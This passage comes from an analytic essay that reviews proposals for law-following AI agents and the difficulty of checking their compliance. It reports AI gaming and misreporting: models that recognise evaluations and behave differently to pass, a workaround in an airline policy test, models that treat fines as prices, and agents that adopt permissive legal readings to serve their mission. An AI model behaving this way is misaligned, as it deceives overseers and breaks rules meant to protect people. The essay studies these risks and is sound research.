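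O'Keefe has argued for some years that obedience to users won't produce this attitude. His essay *Law-Following AI 1* points out that an agent can do exactly what its user intends and still break the law. O'Keefe and colleagues call agents that are loyal but not law-abiding "AI henchmen". They propose that the law impose duties directly on AI agents, and that designers in high-stakes settings give agents "a strong motivation to obey the law" as one of their basic drives. They think the need is greatest in government, where immunity rules often protect officials and the state from lawsuits.

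Earlier scholars mostly imagined programmers translating a few laws into code. O'Keefe and colleagues think this is no longer necessary, because current models can read statutes and cases, and future agents could track changes in the law and consult lawyers on hard questions. But in a passage that Lawfare quotes, they write that their agent must decide whether an act "runs an undue risk of violating the law". A planner rewarded for its mission would gain from setting a high threshold for "undue" risk.

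In *Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law*, Boeglin (2026) argues that earlier writers treated law as an umpire that penalises bad conduct and neglected its use as a coach. He divides the problem of making AI do what people want into four parts: keeping an agent under control, deciding whom it serves, working out what that person wants, and setting ethical limits on it. Law has dealt with all four problems among humans. In his example of a user who asks ChatGPT to book a hotel, the duty of loyalty would stop ChatGPT from choosing a worse room that earns its developer a commission, and criminal law would stop it from blackmailing the hotelier for a discount.

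Boeglin's approach helps somewhat against permissive readings, because duties of good faith and fair dealing already restrain people who keep to the wording of an agreement while defeating its purpose. But the agent also learns to serve its principal's aims. If the principal wants the loosest reading, a loyal agent has reason to adopt it, so the ethical limits have to prevent that.

Kolt and colleagues combine these approaches in their survey, to which O'Keefe and Boeglin contributed. They describe law as a set of rules to obey, a source of methods for interpreting any instruction, and a model for relationships such as the one between an agent and the person it serves. They regard obedience to law as a minimum that other ethical training should build on. They also warn against too much obedience, because an AI system should not carry out laws that support genocide or slavery, and a self-driving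 car that never breaks the speed limit may fail someone who urgently needs a hospital.

Lawfare likewise suggests that agents should probably not obey most laws perfectly, since people resent perfect enforcement even of traffic rules they support. Developers have to avoid refusing too many lawful requests or too few unlawful ones. But any exception is itself open to a range of readings. If the courier's software is allowed to overstay in an emergency, the mission reward favours a broad definition of "emergency".

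A dutiful agent can also be sincerely wrong about its duty. In the airline test, Claude Opus 4.5 decided that its workaround was within policy before using it. A dutiful agent therefore still needs to look for the best reading, and some of the earlier designs could help it find one.

Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, accepts that governments could impose legal duties on AI agents, but doubts that engineers can make the agents obey them. She argues that an agent trained on the letter of the law may find acts that satisfy the wording but defeat the purpose. In her view, training it on the spirit instead would require moral and social judgement, which brings back the disputes about values that law was supposed to avoid.

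The second half of the dilemma seems too strong. A lawyer who dislikes a statute can still work out its purpose from its text, its history and the problem it addressed. She needs some understanding of other people's values, but she doesn't have to share them or decide whose are right. Disputed purposes are still difficult, as the judges' disagreement over Liberty Global's tax scheme showed.

Her other objection, about verification, is harder to answer. She fears "performative compliance", in which an agent behaves lawfully while it expects scrutiny and differently once oversight weakens. She cites experiments in which capable models recognised that they were being evaluated and changed their behaviour to pass. Kolt and colleagues call a similar danger deceptive legal alignment. Developers who train for high scores on a compliance benchmark could accidentally teach a model to break the law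 in ways the benchmark does not detect.

An agent that treats law as a duty and one that treats it as a price behave alike when detection is likely and the penalty is high. To tell them apart, a researcher has to vary the penalty and the chance of detection and see whether compliance changes. Okamoto and colleagues' purchasing experiment did part of this. Some models complied less once the prompt named a small fine, as though the fine were a price. Others still complied every time, as an agent that treats law as a duty would, but they might have broken the rule if the temptation had been larger.

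More testing helps only up to a point. If an agent commits no violations in 3,000 trials, a researcher can be about 95 per cent confident that its violation rate is below one in 1,000. But this result applies only to situations like those in the trials, and an agent that can recognise a trial may behave differently outside one.

Kolt and colleagues note that several existing compliance benchmarks cover narrow areas, such as European privacy law, and that most legal tests of AI measure skill at legal tasks, which a competent lawbreaker would also have. They recommend adding adversarial tests and studies of deployed systems. Hernandez Delgado proposes training that makes lawful conduct part of a model's self-image, a benchmark to detect agents whose compliance depends on context, and monitoring after deployment, with the power to restrict what the agent can do. Monitoring can work without knowledge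 of the agent's motives, but someone must recognise an unlawful act in time to stop it, which is harder when the act rests on a permissive reading and so comes with an argument that it is lawful.
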